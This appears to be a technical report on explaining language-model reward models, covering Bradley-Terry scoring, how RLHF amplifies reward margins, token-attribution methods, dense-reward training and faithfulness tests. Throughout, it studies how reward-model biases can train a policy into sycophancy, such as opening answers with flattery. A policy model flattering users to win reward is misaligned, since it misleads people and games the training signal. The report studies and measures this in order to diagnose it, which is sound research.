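# Token attributions and controlled edits as explanations of language-model reward models

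## What a reward model scores and what there is to explain

A reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number estimating how good the response is. AI developers use reward models to train chatbots. People can't grade every answer a chatbot writes during training, so developers collect a limited set of judgements from people (or from another AI system), train a reward model to predict those judgements, and use it to grade the rest. The chatbot being trained is called the *policy*. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards higher-scoring answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

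A reward model gives a score without reasons. A correct answer may raise the score, but so may a bulleted list, three extra paragraphs or a compliment to the user, and training pushes the policy towards all of them alike. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models as black boxes and notes that it is often unclear what they reward. Explaining a reward model means finding out which features of a response changed its score. That depends on what the score means, which is less than most numbers do.

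### From preference pairs to a score

To build a reward model, a developer usually takes a language model that can already follow instructions and replaces its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that converts the model's internal state into a single number. *RRC* (2026) calls models of this type "discriminative" and those that generate written judgements "generative". This report covers the discriminative type, which *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes as still the standard reward interface in RLHF. Developers have since added another training signal, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces how they came to use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. In its outline of how the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was trained, preference-based reward models appear in the last of four stages, to polish general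 behaviour.

The training data consist of comparisons between responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, for which about 40 contractors produced the demonstrations and comparisons. They ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. The reward model's data covered 33,000 prompts.

A formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model, connects the pairs to the scores. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to one prompt. The probability that a labeller prefers A is then

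P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

If the two scores are equal, A wins 50% of the time. If A's score is higher by 1, A wins 73% of the time. A gap of 2 raises this to 88%, and a gap of 4 to 98%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins.

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the labeller's choice. If the model scores the preferred response 2 points above the other, the penalty is 0.13. If it scores that response 2 points below, the penalty is 2.13 and the update to the model's weights is larger. The labels record only which response the labeller preferred, so the model never receives a target score for an individual response.

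The preference labels are also noisy. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The project's reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of other labellers with 69.6% accuracy.

### Only differences within a prompt carry meaning

Take a trained reward model and add 10 to every score for one prompt, then subtract 3 from every score for another. Formally, replace r(x, y) with r(x, y) + c(x), where x is the prompt, y the response and c any function of the prompt alone. For two responses to the same prompt,

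[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Adding the same constant c to the scores of both responses in a comparison doesn't change their Bradley-Terry probabilities or the training loss, because the constant cancels. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore can't determine c. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) treats two reward functions that differ in this way as equivalent. The InstructGPT team had to choose a zero point by hand, and shifted the scores so that responses written by its labellers averaged zero.

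The freedom to add a separate constant to the scores for each prompt comes from the training data, which normally pair responses to the same prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory does not require this pairing. If labellers compared answers to different prompts, the loss would depend on the difference between the two prompts' constants, so the data would constrain that difference. Training on absolute ratings also determines the constant for each prompt.

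The second is that an arbitrary constant can still be informative by accident. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, used reward models to pick the top 30% of a pool of responses to many different prompts. They then subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated answers to the same prompt, and selected again. The subtraction left every within-prompt ranking intact, but the human helpfulness ratings of the selected responses fell for all six open reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. For the three models trained on pairs, the drop was 0.15 to 0.33. Their offsets evidently contained some information about which prompts tend to get good answers, although the pairwise loss does not require it. This matters a good deal when filtering a dataset across prompts, but not when choosing between two answers to the same prompt.

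The question "why did this response score 4.1?" has no answer on its own, because a model that scored it 14.1 could produce exactly the same rankings. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) make the related point that the meaning of the raw output is unclear outside a comparison, while traditional explanation methods usually need an output that people can interpret.

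An explanation of a score therefore needs a stated comparison. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to reheat rice. Response A gives sound advice at length and scores 4.1. Response B gives the same advice in half the words and scores 3.6. Response C is as long as A but gets the facts wrong, and scores 0.9. A scores higher than B because it is longer, and higher than C because it is accurate. Both explanations are right, but someone who asked only about A's score could be given either one, and would form a quite different picture of the reward model depending on which they got.

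### How the policy uses the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-n*, which means drawing n responses from an existing model, scoring them all and keeping the one with the highest score. Developers do this to answer users and to make data for further training. Only the order of the scores matters. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that a particular response is selected. Let F be the share of the original model's samples that score no higher than that response, and G the share that score strictly lower. If no two different responses tie, the probability is Fⁿ − Gⁿ. The selected response therefore comes from the top-scoring 1% of samples 1% of the time with one draw, 15% of the time with 16 draws and 63% of the time with 100.

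Best-of-n can shift a model's output distribution only by a limited amount. Researchers usually measure this shift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. They had long quoted log n − (n−1)/n as the divergence between best-of-n and the original model, but Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is an upper bound, and sometimes a loose one. At n = 16, the bound is 1.84.

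Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, and it can go much further. The standard objective is to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a *reference policy*, normally the model as it stood before this stage. The coefficient β sets the price of drifting away. This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues restate from earlier work:

optimal probability of y ∝ reference probability of y × exp(r(x, y) / β)

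A prompt constant cancels here as well, since it multiplies the weight of every response to that prompt by the same factor. The size of the reward differences between responses still matters. Suppose the reward model adds a bonus of 0.5 to any response that opens by praising the question, and β is 0.1. At the optimum, the odds of opening with praise are exp(0.5 / 0.1) = exp(5), or about 148, times what they would be under the same reward without the bonus. A policy that would otherwise open with praise in 0.1% of its answers now does so in about 13% of them, and one that would have done so in 10% now does so in 94%.

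By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.5 corresponds to a 62% preference. This is a weak preference, but with a small β the optimal policy follows it almost always. Training may not reach the optimum, so the multiplier of 148 indicates the direction and scale of the pressure rather than a forecast of the result. But β can also be smaller than 0.1. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.02 in one experiment, which gives the same bonus an exponent of 25 and a multiplier of about 72 billion.

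The two methods therefore need different things from an explanation. Doubling every score does not change the result of best-of-n, because the ranking stays the same. Under KL-regularised training, it is equivalent to halving β, as Lamparth and colleagues note, and would raise the multiplier in the example from 148 to about 22,000. Two reward models that rank every pair identically can thus produce different policies. Explaining which response wins is enough for best-of-n, but reinforcement learning also depends on the margin. Because the policy changes during training, it may write responses unlike those on which anyone examined the reward model, and the margins on these responses matter too.

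### One comparison or the whole reward

A *local* explanation accounts for one score difference, or for the model's behaviour close to one pair of responses. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that asks for advice about school exams. They alter the response that the reward model scored higher. A vaguer, less helpful version loses some reward but still beats the other response. They call this edit a *semifactual*, because the response would have won even if it had been vaguer. A version that encourages cheating scores below the other response. They call this edit a *counterfactual*, because the response would have lost if it had encouraged cheating. The example doesn't show whether these edits would have the same effects on a different prompt, such as a question about tax law.

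A *global* account describes the reward model as a whole. In the demanding sense, it would predict scores across all the inputs that matter, including ones no one has examined. Researchers usually report something more modest, a summary over a particular dataset. Jiang and colleagues count how often changes to an attribute flip the preference over many comparisons, and treat the result as the model's global sensitivity to that attribute. Reber and colleagues estimate an *average effect*, the mean change in score when an attribute such as positive sentiment is switched on and everything else stays fixed. These summaries can be correct as averages and still be a poor guide to the next response.

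### When a preference counts as a bias

If a probe establishes that a reward model favours numbered lists, that alone is not a criticism of the model, because readers may favour them too. Here, a *bias* means a consistent preference that departs from a stated standard outside the reward model.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built this requirement into their measurements. They made pairs of responses in which one version had more of some feature, such as jargon or list formatting, and computed two figures. The *skew rate* is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature. The *miscalibration rate* is the share in which the model and a majority of three human judges disagree. List formatting shows why one needs both. Preference models chose the more structured version in 89.5% of cases, which sounds damning. But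 people tended to choose it as well, and miscalibration for the reward models was only about 15%, the lowest of the five features in the study. For vagueness and jargon it was above 50%. (The human judgements covered 100 pairs per feature, so each of these rates could be off by several points.)

Matching skew rates don't guarantee agreement either. If a model and a human panel each prefer the jargon-heavy version in 80% of pairs, they can still disagree on up to 40% of the pairs, because their exceptions may be different pairs.

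Human judgements cost money, so many studies use another language model as the judge instead. This choice can reverse the conclusion about a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that LLM judges preferred the sycophantic version of a response about 75% to 85% of the time, against roughly 50% for people. A reward model with a skew rate of 80% would therefore look well calibrated compared with the LLM judges and badly biased compared with people. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) reports that LLM judges favour brevity relative to human raters, so a reward model whose preference for longer answers exactly matched people's would look biased compared with an LLM judge. Even a judge that has agreed well with people before may not do so on new texts. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used an LLM judge with a good record on an earlier set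 of stories. On 60 new pairs, the judge picked the reasoning model's story 59 times, while human readers picked it 55.2% of the time.

Human judges also disagree with one another, as Lamparth and colleagues show with examples from earlier work. Three psychiatrists who rated the same responses with the same rubric reached reliability coefficients of only 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 would be perfect consistency. Interviews traced the differences to incompatible clinical frameworks, not carelessness. In another study, the rule "prefer neutrality over information" matched 58.0% of the relevant human choices in one preference dataset and 40.8% in another. A reward model that followed this rule would roughly agree with the first group of people and disagree with the second. A claim that a reward model is biased therefore needs to specify whose judgments it is being compared with and which prompts they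 judged.

### Three ways to probe a score

Researchers use three main types of probe to find out what a score depends on, and each uses a different comparison. *Token attribution* divides a score, or the difference between two scores, among the words and word fragments of the text, measured against a *baseline* that represents their absence. *Ablation* deletes or masks part of a response and compares the score of what is left with the original score. A *controlled rewrite* produces a new version of the response that should differ in only one attribute, such as length or flattery, and compares the scores of the two versions.

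## Computing how much each token contributes to a reward score

Researchers compute token attributions in several ways, and two sensible methods can give quite different results for the same response and reward model, even when both are computed exactly. This happens because a sentence's effect on the score depends on the rest of the response, and the methods measure that effect in different contexts.

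An invented example makes the differences easy to see. A response has a flattering opener (F), an answer (A) and a closing list (L). Someone removes the parts in every possible combination and scores what is left:

| Parts kept | none | F | A | L | FA | FL | AL | FAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

The score when only the parts in S remain is v(S), so v(FA) is 2.6. The flattery by itself lowers the score by 0.5, but adding it to the answer alone raises the score by 0.6.

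### The methods and their cost

The cheapest approach follows the score as the response grows. Token t gets the score of the text up to and including t, minus the score of the text just before it:

c_t = r(x, y₁…y_t) − r(x, y₁…y_{t−1})

*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) computes all of these *prefix increments* in one pass through the reward model. The model processes text from left to right, so its internal state at token t doesn't depend on later tokens, and the layer that converts the final state into a score can convert any earlier state too. The increments add up to the score of the response minus the score of the prompt alone. In the example, F gets −0.5, A gets 2.6 − (−0.5) = 3.1, and L gets 3.0 − 2.6 = 0.4. The answer's increment is larger than the whole response's score of 3.0 because it also includes the answer's effect on the value of the flattery. Prefix scores are also somewhat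 suspect, because preference training normally compares complete responses and doesn't train the model to score half a sentence.

*Leave-one-out deletion* starts from the finished response, removes one piece and records the drop:

d_i = v(everything) − v(everything except i)

The flattery contributes 3.0 − 2.2 = 0.8, the answer 2.2 and the list 0.4. These contributions add up to 3.4, although the response scored only 3.0, because the method does not guarantee that the two match. Redundancy can instead make the total lower than the score. If a response opens with two compliments and either one would earn the full bonus, deleting just one doesn't change the score, so both get zero. A response of N tokens needs N + 1 passes through the reward model, one for the original and one for each deletion.

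Gradients offer a shortcut. A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers, its *embedding*, before any further processing. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, replace a token's embedding eᵢ with the embedding e₀ of a null token, and define the token's contribution as the drop in score. To avoid N separate passes, they estimate the drop from the *gradient*, which is the rate at which the score changes as each number in the embedding changes:

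drop for token i ≈ gradient of r at eᵢ · (eᵢ − e₀)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. One forward and one backward pass give the gradients for every token. Wu and colleagues apply the formula to a model that grades single steps of mathematical reasoning, but it works for any differentiable reward model.

If e₀ is all zeros, the formula becomes *gradient times input*. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies this version to a chat model acting as a judge, using the gradient of the log-probability of the judge's verdict.

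A gradient measures how the score responds to a tiny change, so it can miss the effect of removing a whole word. Suppose the score depends on the strength z of some praise by the formula 1 − (1 − z)², where z is 0 for no praise and 1 for the praise as written. Removing the praise lowers the score from 1 to 0, but the gradient at z = 1 is zero, so the praise gets no credit.

*Integrated gradients*, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline b to the actual embeddings e:

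IGᵢ = (eᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [gradient of r with respect to eᵢ, at b + α(e − b)] dα

In the praise example, the slope falls steadily from 2 to 0 along the path, so its average is 1 and the praise gets its full point. The contributions add up to r(e) − r(b), apart from numerical error. The method needs a forward and a backward pass at every point on the path, and there are usually dozens or hundreds of points. Embeddings partway along the path, such as one halfway between "great" and a blank, don't correspond to any text, so the result depends partly on how the reward model behaves on inputs that no user could type.

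LIME, a method that Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, treats the reward model as a sealed box. One creates many versions of the response with random tokens masked, scores them all and fits a simple additive formula to the scores. Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, give the general form:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_N z_N

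Here zᵢ is 1 if token i is present and 0 if a mask replaces it, and φᵢ is the token's contribution. The fit minimises the weighted squared error over the sampled versions, optionally with a penalty on complicated formulas. LIME normally gives more weight to versions that resemble the original. Each version requires one pass through the reward model, and the user chooses how many versions to sample.

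The choice of weights decides whether the flattery or the list looks more important. Fitting the formula to all eight versions in the example with equal weights gives F 0.175, A 2.125 and L 0.725. Fitting it to only the full response and the three versions that lack one part gives exactly the deletion results, 0.8, 2.2 and 0.4. The equal-weight formula also predicts a score of +0.05 for the flattery by itself, when the real score is −0.5. An additive formula cannot represent flattery that lowers the score in one setting and raises it in another.

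*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. Imagine that the parts of the response arrive in a random order, and record how much each one changes the score when it arrives. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, write it as

φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

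Three parts can be added in six orders. The flattery comes first in two of them and changes the score by −0.5 each time. It comes after only the answer in one order (+0.6), after only the list in another (−0.2), and last in two (+0.8 each). These changes total 1.0, and a sixth of that is 0.17. The same calculation gives 2.12 for the answer and 0.72 for the list. Apart from rounding, the three values add up to the full score of 3.0, as Shapley values always do when v(none) is zero.

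Exact Shapley values require a score for each of the 2^N subsets, which is about 10⁹⁰ passes through the reward model for a response of 300 tokens. Cao and colleagues use units larger than tokens and compute a related quantity, the Owen value. They arrange the units in groups and, for each unit, skip most of the combinations that would split another group. This reduces the number of passes to roughly N². Owen values don't generally equal Shapley values, although Koo and colleagues state that they provably do. If F and A form a group in the example, the list's Owen value is 0.70, while its Shapley value is 0.72. The gap is small here, and Cao and colleagues rightly describe the method as an approximation.

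*Attention weights* require almost no extra computation. In each layer, a transformer (the standard design for language models) builds its new state at a position as a weighted mixture of information from the other positions. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take the weights that the last layer uses at the final token, rescale them to add up to 1 over the response, and multiply each by the score. The results are hard to defend as an explanation, because a weight measures how much information the model takes from a position, but not whether that information raised or lowered the score. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that every token's share therefore has the same sign as the total. The total also includes the arbitrary prompt constant from the previous section. Subtracting 5 from every score for this prompt would change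 a response's score from 3.0 to −2.0 and flip every token's contribution from positive to negative.

Cao and colleagues add that attention weights from the last layer don't reflect computation in earlier layers. In their example from a film review, a large share of the attention went to the final full stop. By the last layer, the state at the full stop may have absorbed much of the sentence, so its weight is a poor guide to which words raised the reward score. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, found attention weights and integrated gradients inaccurate in most tests with known answers, though they tested language models, not reward models.

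| Method | Passes for N pieces | F | A | L | Contributions add up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix increments | 1 | −0.5 | 3.1 | 0.4 | score minus prompt-only score |
| Leave-one-out | N + 1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.4 | no fixed total |
| Gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | – | – | – | roughly, score minus score of zero embeddings |
| Integrated gradients | dozens or hundreds, forward and backward | – | – | – | score minus baseline score |
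| LIME, equal weights | 1 per sampled version | 0.175 | 2.125 | 0.725 | roughly, score minus φ₀ |
| Shapley values | 2^N | 0.17 | 2.12 | 0.72 | score minus v(none) |
| Attention weights | 1 | – | – | – | score |

(Gradients and attention need a real model, so the example can't supply figures for them.)

### Why deletion and Shapley values disagree

The flattery matters twice as much as the list when measured by deletion, but about a quarter as much when measured by Shapley values. Both calculations are correct and use the same eight scores.

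The difference comes from *interactions*, the amounts by which parts score more or less together than the sum of their separate scores. F scores −0.5 and A scores 2.0, which add up to 1.5, but together they score 2.6, so their interaction is +1.1. The interaction between F and L is +0.3. Between A and L it is −0.8, because a list raises the score a lot when there is no answer but only a little when there is one. A further −0.1 appears only when all three parts are present.

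Deletion assigns each part the full value of every interaction that involves it. Flattery gets −0.5 + 1.1 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the list gets 1.0 + 0.3 − 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.4. Shapley values split each interaction equally among the parts involved, so flattery gets −0.5 + 0.55 + 0.15 − 0.03 = 0.17 and the list gets 1.0 + 0.15 − 0.4 − 0.03 = 0.72. Prefix increments assign each interaction to whichever of its parts comes last. With no interactions, all three methods would give the same values.

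The deletion result is the right number for someone who worries that a policy will learn to flatter. The policy already writes answers and lists, and it gains 0.8 by putting a compliment in front of them. The Shapley value averages in the effect of flattery on responses that contain no answer, which a competent policy would rarely write. By the formula for the optimal policy in the previous section, with β at 0.1, a bonus of 0.8 multiplies the odds of a flattering opener by about 3,000, whereas the Shapley value of 0.17 gives a multiplier of about 5.

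### Choosing a baseline, a unit and a comparison

Every method except attention needs some way to represent missing text. Zhang and colleagues use zero embeddings, Koo and colleagues use a mask symbol, and Cao and colleagues use blank spaces. Wu and colleagues use the padding token, which normally fills unused space in a batch of texts. They argue that it carries little meaning inside a response because it almost never appears there, and that, unlike an artificial vector, it appeared in the reward model's training.

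These technical solutions leave open what a phrase should be compared with. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that a response scores 3.0 with its flattering opener, 2.7 with "Here is the answer." in its place, and 2.2 with no opener. The flattery then adds 0.3 compared with a neutral opener and 0.8 compared with none, and the 0.5 difference is the reward for having any opener. Cao and colleagues mention the more principled option of keeping some units fixed, letting the policy write the rest many times, and averaging the scores, but they use blanks because blanks are practical. Averaging would compare a phrase with what the policy would otherwise have written there, which is probably the comparison one wants, but it would require many generated responses for every subset of units kept fixed.

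The size of the units also matters. Single tokens give the finest detail, but flattery usually spans several tokens. Deleting "great" from "What a great question!" still leaves an opener, and a slightly odd one. Cao and colleagues use tokens for very short responses, grammatical phrases for medium ones and sentences for long ones. Twelve sentences have only 4,096 subsets, few enough to compute the Shapley values exactly. On a summarisation task, token-level Shapley values produced less reward per hour of computing than attention weights did, while phrase-level values produced more. Larger units hide some detail, though, because a sentence that contains a correct fact and a compliment gets one number for both.

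Because of the prompt constant, attributing the difference between two responses' scores is often better than attributing a single score. Deletion and prefix increments already cancel the constant, because they always subtract one score from another for the same prompt. Shapley values cancel it only if v(none) is the reward model's real score for the prompt with everything removed. Cao and colleagues instead define v(none) as zero, so adding 10 to every other score would raise the value of each of the three parts in the example by 3.33, because each part comes first in a third of the orders.

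Researchers already attribute the difference between two outputs of an ordinary language model to its input tokens. *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions* (2023) uses a contrastive method that compares the model's answer with a "foil", such as the correct answer to a question that the model got wrong. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the log-odds of the label "high" versus "low". In both cases the two options are outputs for the same input, so one gradient is enough to attribute the difference between them.

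A reward model scores two responses as separate inputs, which complicates attributing the difference between their scores. One can attribute each score separately and subtract the totals, but this accounts for the whole difference only if both baselines have the same score. An empty response meets this condition because it is the same text in both cases. Padding of the same length as each response may not, because 300 padding tokens can score differently from 150, leaving part of the difference unassigned to any token. The alternative is to use one response as the baseline for the other. If two responses differ in three places, one can score all eight combinations of the differing passages and compute Shapley values that add up to r(A) − r(B). This method swaps passages instead of removing them, but it needs two responses that line up, and most pairs in preference data don't.

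### Token attributions as training rewards

The main published use of these methods on reward models is to train policies faster, not to explain scores. In standard RLHF, the policy writes perhaps several hundred tokens and gets one score at the end. Because this reward is *sparse*, the learning algorithm must infer which tokens contributed to the score. A token attribution turns the score into a *dense* reward, with some amount for each token.

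Chan and colleagues introduced the attention method for this purpose. They compared it with the sparse reward and with a *uniform* division, which gives every token an equal share. They trained a small model, GPT-2, to write positive film reviews, a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, and a 7-billion-parameter model to reply to users. The average reward during training was:

| Task | Sparse | Uniform | Attention |
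|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On film reviews, the attention method needed fewer than half the steps to reach the sparse reward's best level. In dialogue, an automatic judge preferred the attention policy's responses to the sparse-reward policy's 69% of the time. Dividing the reward equally among tokens (the uniform column) uses no information about which tokens mattered, yet in dialogue it achieved 86% of the improvement that attention did. When Chan and colleagues forced the film reviews to be longer, sparse training became unstable, but the dense methods, including the uniform one, stayed stable.

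Attention did worse in a study by Li and colleagues, who used PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a LLaMA-7B model to answer questions. The starting model's average test score was −1.85. Training raised it to 1.46 with the sparse reward (no redistribution), to 3.48 with prefix increments, and to only −0.43 with attention. GPT-4 judged the prefix-trained policy better than the starting model in 59.5% of comparisons, with 20% ties, and the sparse-trained policy better in 33.5%, with 35% ties.

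Cao and colleagues reported the highest test reward on all three of their tasks when they trained with Shapley values. On summaries, Shapley values scored 4.35, against 1.60 for the sparse reward and 1.68 for a uniform division. In dialogue, the scores were 7.31, 6.93 and 6.17, respectively. The advantage was smaller when language models judged the outputs. They chose the Shapley-trained summaries over the sparse-trained ones 61.2% of the time, and the Shapley-trained dialogue responses 56.3% of the time. Unlike attention weights, Shapley values can also be negative. In one film review, "moving" got +4.0 and "powerful" +2.2, while words in the phrase "disturbing to sit through" got negative values.

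In a more elaborate method, Koo and colleagues assumed that individual attributions are noisy and used a search to set how much weight to give each kind. They first computed Shapley or LIME contributions for every token. (The Shapley method and its software package are both called SHAP.) They then converted the contributions into positive shares that add up to 1, multiplied the shares by the score and mixed the result with the original sparse reward. To choose the mixing weights, they used *Bayesian optimisation*, a way of searching for good settings when each trial takes a lot of computation. They ran 25 short training trials of 80 samples each, looking for the weights that gave the highest average reward on validation prompts. The first five trials used weights spread across the available range, and the rest used weights chosen with a statistical model of the earlier results. They then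 did a full training run with the best weights.

They did this on two dialogue datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. The win rates below compare each policy with the model before reinforcement learning, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and correcting for length.

| Reward for the policy | HH-RLHF reward | Win rate | UltraFeedback reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 5.94 | 48.7% | 4.35 | 57.6% |
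| Attention | 6.24 | 51.4% | 4.42 | 61.4% |
| SHAP, fixed weight | 5.91 | 54.0% | 4.46 | 53.8% |
| LIME, fixed weight | 5.86 | 54.4% | 4.46 | 59.2% |
| SHAP and LIME, searched weights | 6.58 | 56.3% | 4.51 | 64.8% |
| SHAP, LIME and attention, searched weights | 5.74 | 51.0% | 4.44 | 59.6% |

The mixture of SHAP and LIME achieved the highest reward on both datasets. Without the search, neither SHAP nor LIME achieved a higher reward than the sparse-reward baseline on HH-RLHF, although both had higher win rates. On UltraFeedback, SHAP had a lower win rate than the baseline. Adding attention to the best mixture made all the results worse. A perfect search would have avoided this by setting attention's weight to zero, and Koo and colleagues attribute the failure to the small number of trials. They give no margins of error, so gaps of two or three points are weak evidence of a real difference.

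The conversion to positive shares also removes information that an explanation would need. In the invented example, it turns the prefix increments of −0.5, 3.1 and 0.4 into rewards of 0.07, 2.74 and 0.18, so the flattery's half-point penalty becomes a small reward.

### Why better training does not validate an attribution

It is tempting to conclude that if a policy learns faster from an attribution, the attribution must have found the tokens that really drove the score. This doesn't follow, and the reason is simple. Let r₁, …, r_T be any rewards for the individual tokens that add up to r(x, y). Without discounting, which would make later rewards count for less, the *return* of a response is just the sum of its rewards. The expected return of a policy π is then

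J(π) = E[r₁ + … + r_T] = E[r(x, y)]

Every policy would have the same expected return whether all 3.0 points in the example went to the flattery or were divided among the tokens at random, so the best policy would stay the best. Prefix increments leave out the score of the prompt alone, but this is another constant for a given prompt and does not change which policy is best.

Chan, Li, Cao, Koo and their colleagues all use a version of this argument to reassure readers that redistributing the reward won't corrupt the goal of training, and the argument mostly supports them. But it also implies that an inaccurate division of the reward has the same optimum as an accurate one, so we can't use an improvement in the policy to determine whether the division is accurate.

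How the score is divided among tokens does affect how easily the algorithm learns. Li and colleagues added random noise to the token rewards and subtracted the total noise from the last token, so that the sum stayed the same. Training with these rewards still worked better than training with the sparse reward, even when the noise varied as much as the rewards themselves, so a division can help training without being a good explanation of the score.

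Wu and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence. They found that training went better when they ignored the sign of each token's contribution and used only its size. Knowing whether a token helped or hurt is surely part of a correct explanation, and throwing it away improved the results. (They suggest that an imbalance between positive and negative terms caused the problem. Their token rewards also don't add up to the original score, so the invariance argument doesn't cover their method.)

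How the reward is divided among tokens can slow learning or speed it up. Dividing it by attention did worse than the sparse reward in Li and colleagues' experiment, and dividing it uniformly did worse in two others. But giving credit to a token may help a learning algorithm because the token comes early in the response, or because the reward there varies little from sample to sample. Neither property makes the token's share a correct account of what the score depends on.

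To reduce noise, reinforcement learning algorithms usually credit a token only with the rewards that arrive from that token onwards. This is valid as long as earlier rewards don't depend on later tokens. Prefix increments meet that condition, but Shapley values and attention shares don't, because they are computed from the finished response and a later sentence can change the reward for an earlier one. The algorithm ignores that effect, so training may not move towards the best policy, even though splitting the reward across tokens leaves that policy unchanged in theory.

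### Using attributions to diagnose a bias

All of this work measures success by the quality of the trained policy. A short search of preprints found no study that used token attributions to discover that a reward model favors flattery or bullet points. The nearest match, *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), concerns language models, not reward models. A wider search might find such a study, but this use is clearly uncommon.

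The training papers occasionally include observations of this kind. Koo and colleagues noticed that, in an example from UltraFeedback, almost all of their methods gave considerable weight to the token that ends the response. They suspect this is because the reward model learned to produce its score at that position. Their guess is plausible, but it is about one example and concerns how the model computes its score more than what it rewards.

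Diagnosing whether a reward model favours flattery would require collecting the contributions of flattering phrases over many responses, comparing them with those of neutral phrases in the same positions, and checking the result against human judgements. A page of text coloured by token contribution is not enough. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* describes its own attribution maps as an illustration, not a statistical test.

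Some biases also have no location in the text. If a reward model adds 0.01 for every token and nothing else affects its score, a 300-token response scores 3.0. Replacing any one token with padding, as Wu and colleagues do, leaves the response at 300 tokens, so every contribution is zero. Deleting the token instead gives each one a contribution of 0.01. The second result is correct, but the reader sees only 300 tokens highlighted in the same faint colour.

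## Testing whether token contributions are faithful

An attribution is *faithful* if it correctly identifies what a score depends on, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, warn that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. A map that highlights the correct answer but not the compliment would look right to most developers, even if the compliment had added 0.8 points to the score. Asking people whether a map looks sensible therefore doesn't test whether it is faithful. Researchers instead compare the attribution with the model's behaviour. They delete the parts that the attribution ranks highest, keep only those parts, randomise the model, or plant a bias and check whether the method finds it.

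### Deleting or keeping the top-ranked parts

*Comprehensiveness* is the fall in the score after one deletes the top-ranked parts. If those parts drove the score, the fall should be large. *Sufficiency* is the fall after one keeps only those parts, and here a small fall is good. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes comprehensiveness as a test of whether the highlighted tokens are necessary, and sufficiency as a test of whether they are nearly enough on their own. DeYoung and colleagues defined both for classifiers, using the probability of the predicted class. For a reward model, one can use the score instead:

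comprehensiveness = v(everything) − v(everything except the top parts)

sufficiency gap = v(everything) − v(only the top parts)

Both are differences between scores for the same prompt, so the arbitrary prompt constant cancels.

In the three-part example, leave-one-out deletion ranked the answer first and the flattery second, while Shapley values ranked the answer first and the list second. Testing the top two parts gives:

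| Method | Top two | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score of them alone | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | A, F | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Shapley values | A, L | −0.5 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Shapley values do better than deletion on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. Choosing two parts at random would give an average comprehensiveness of 2.17, so the deletion ranking does slightly worse than chance on comprehensiveness, even though every number in it is exact.

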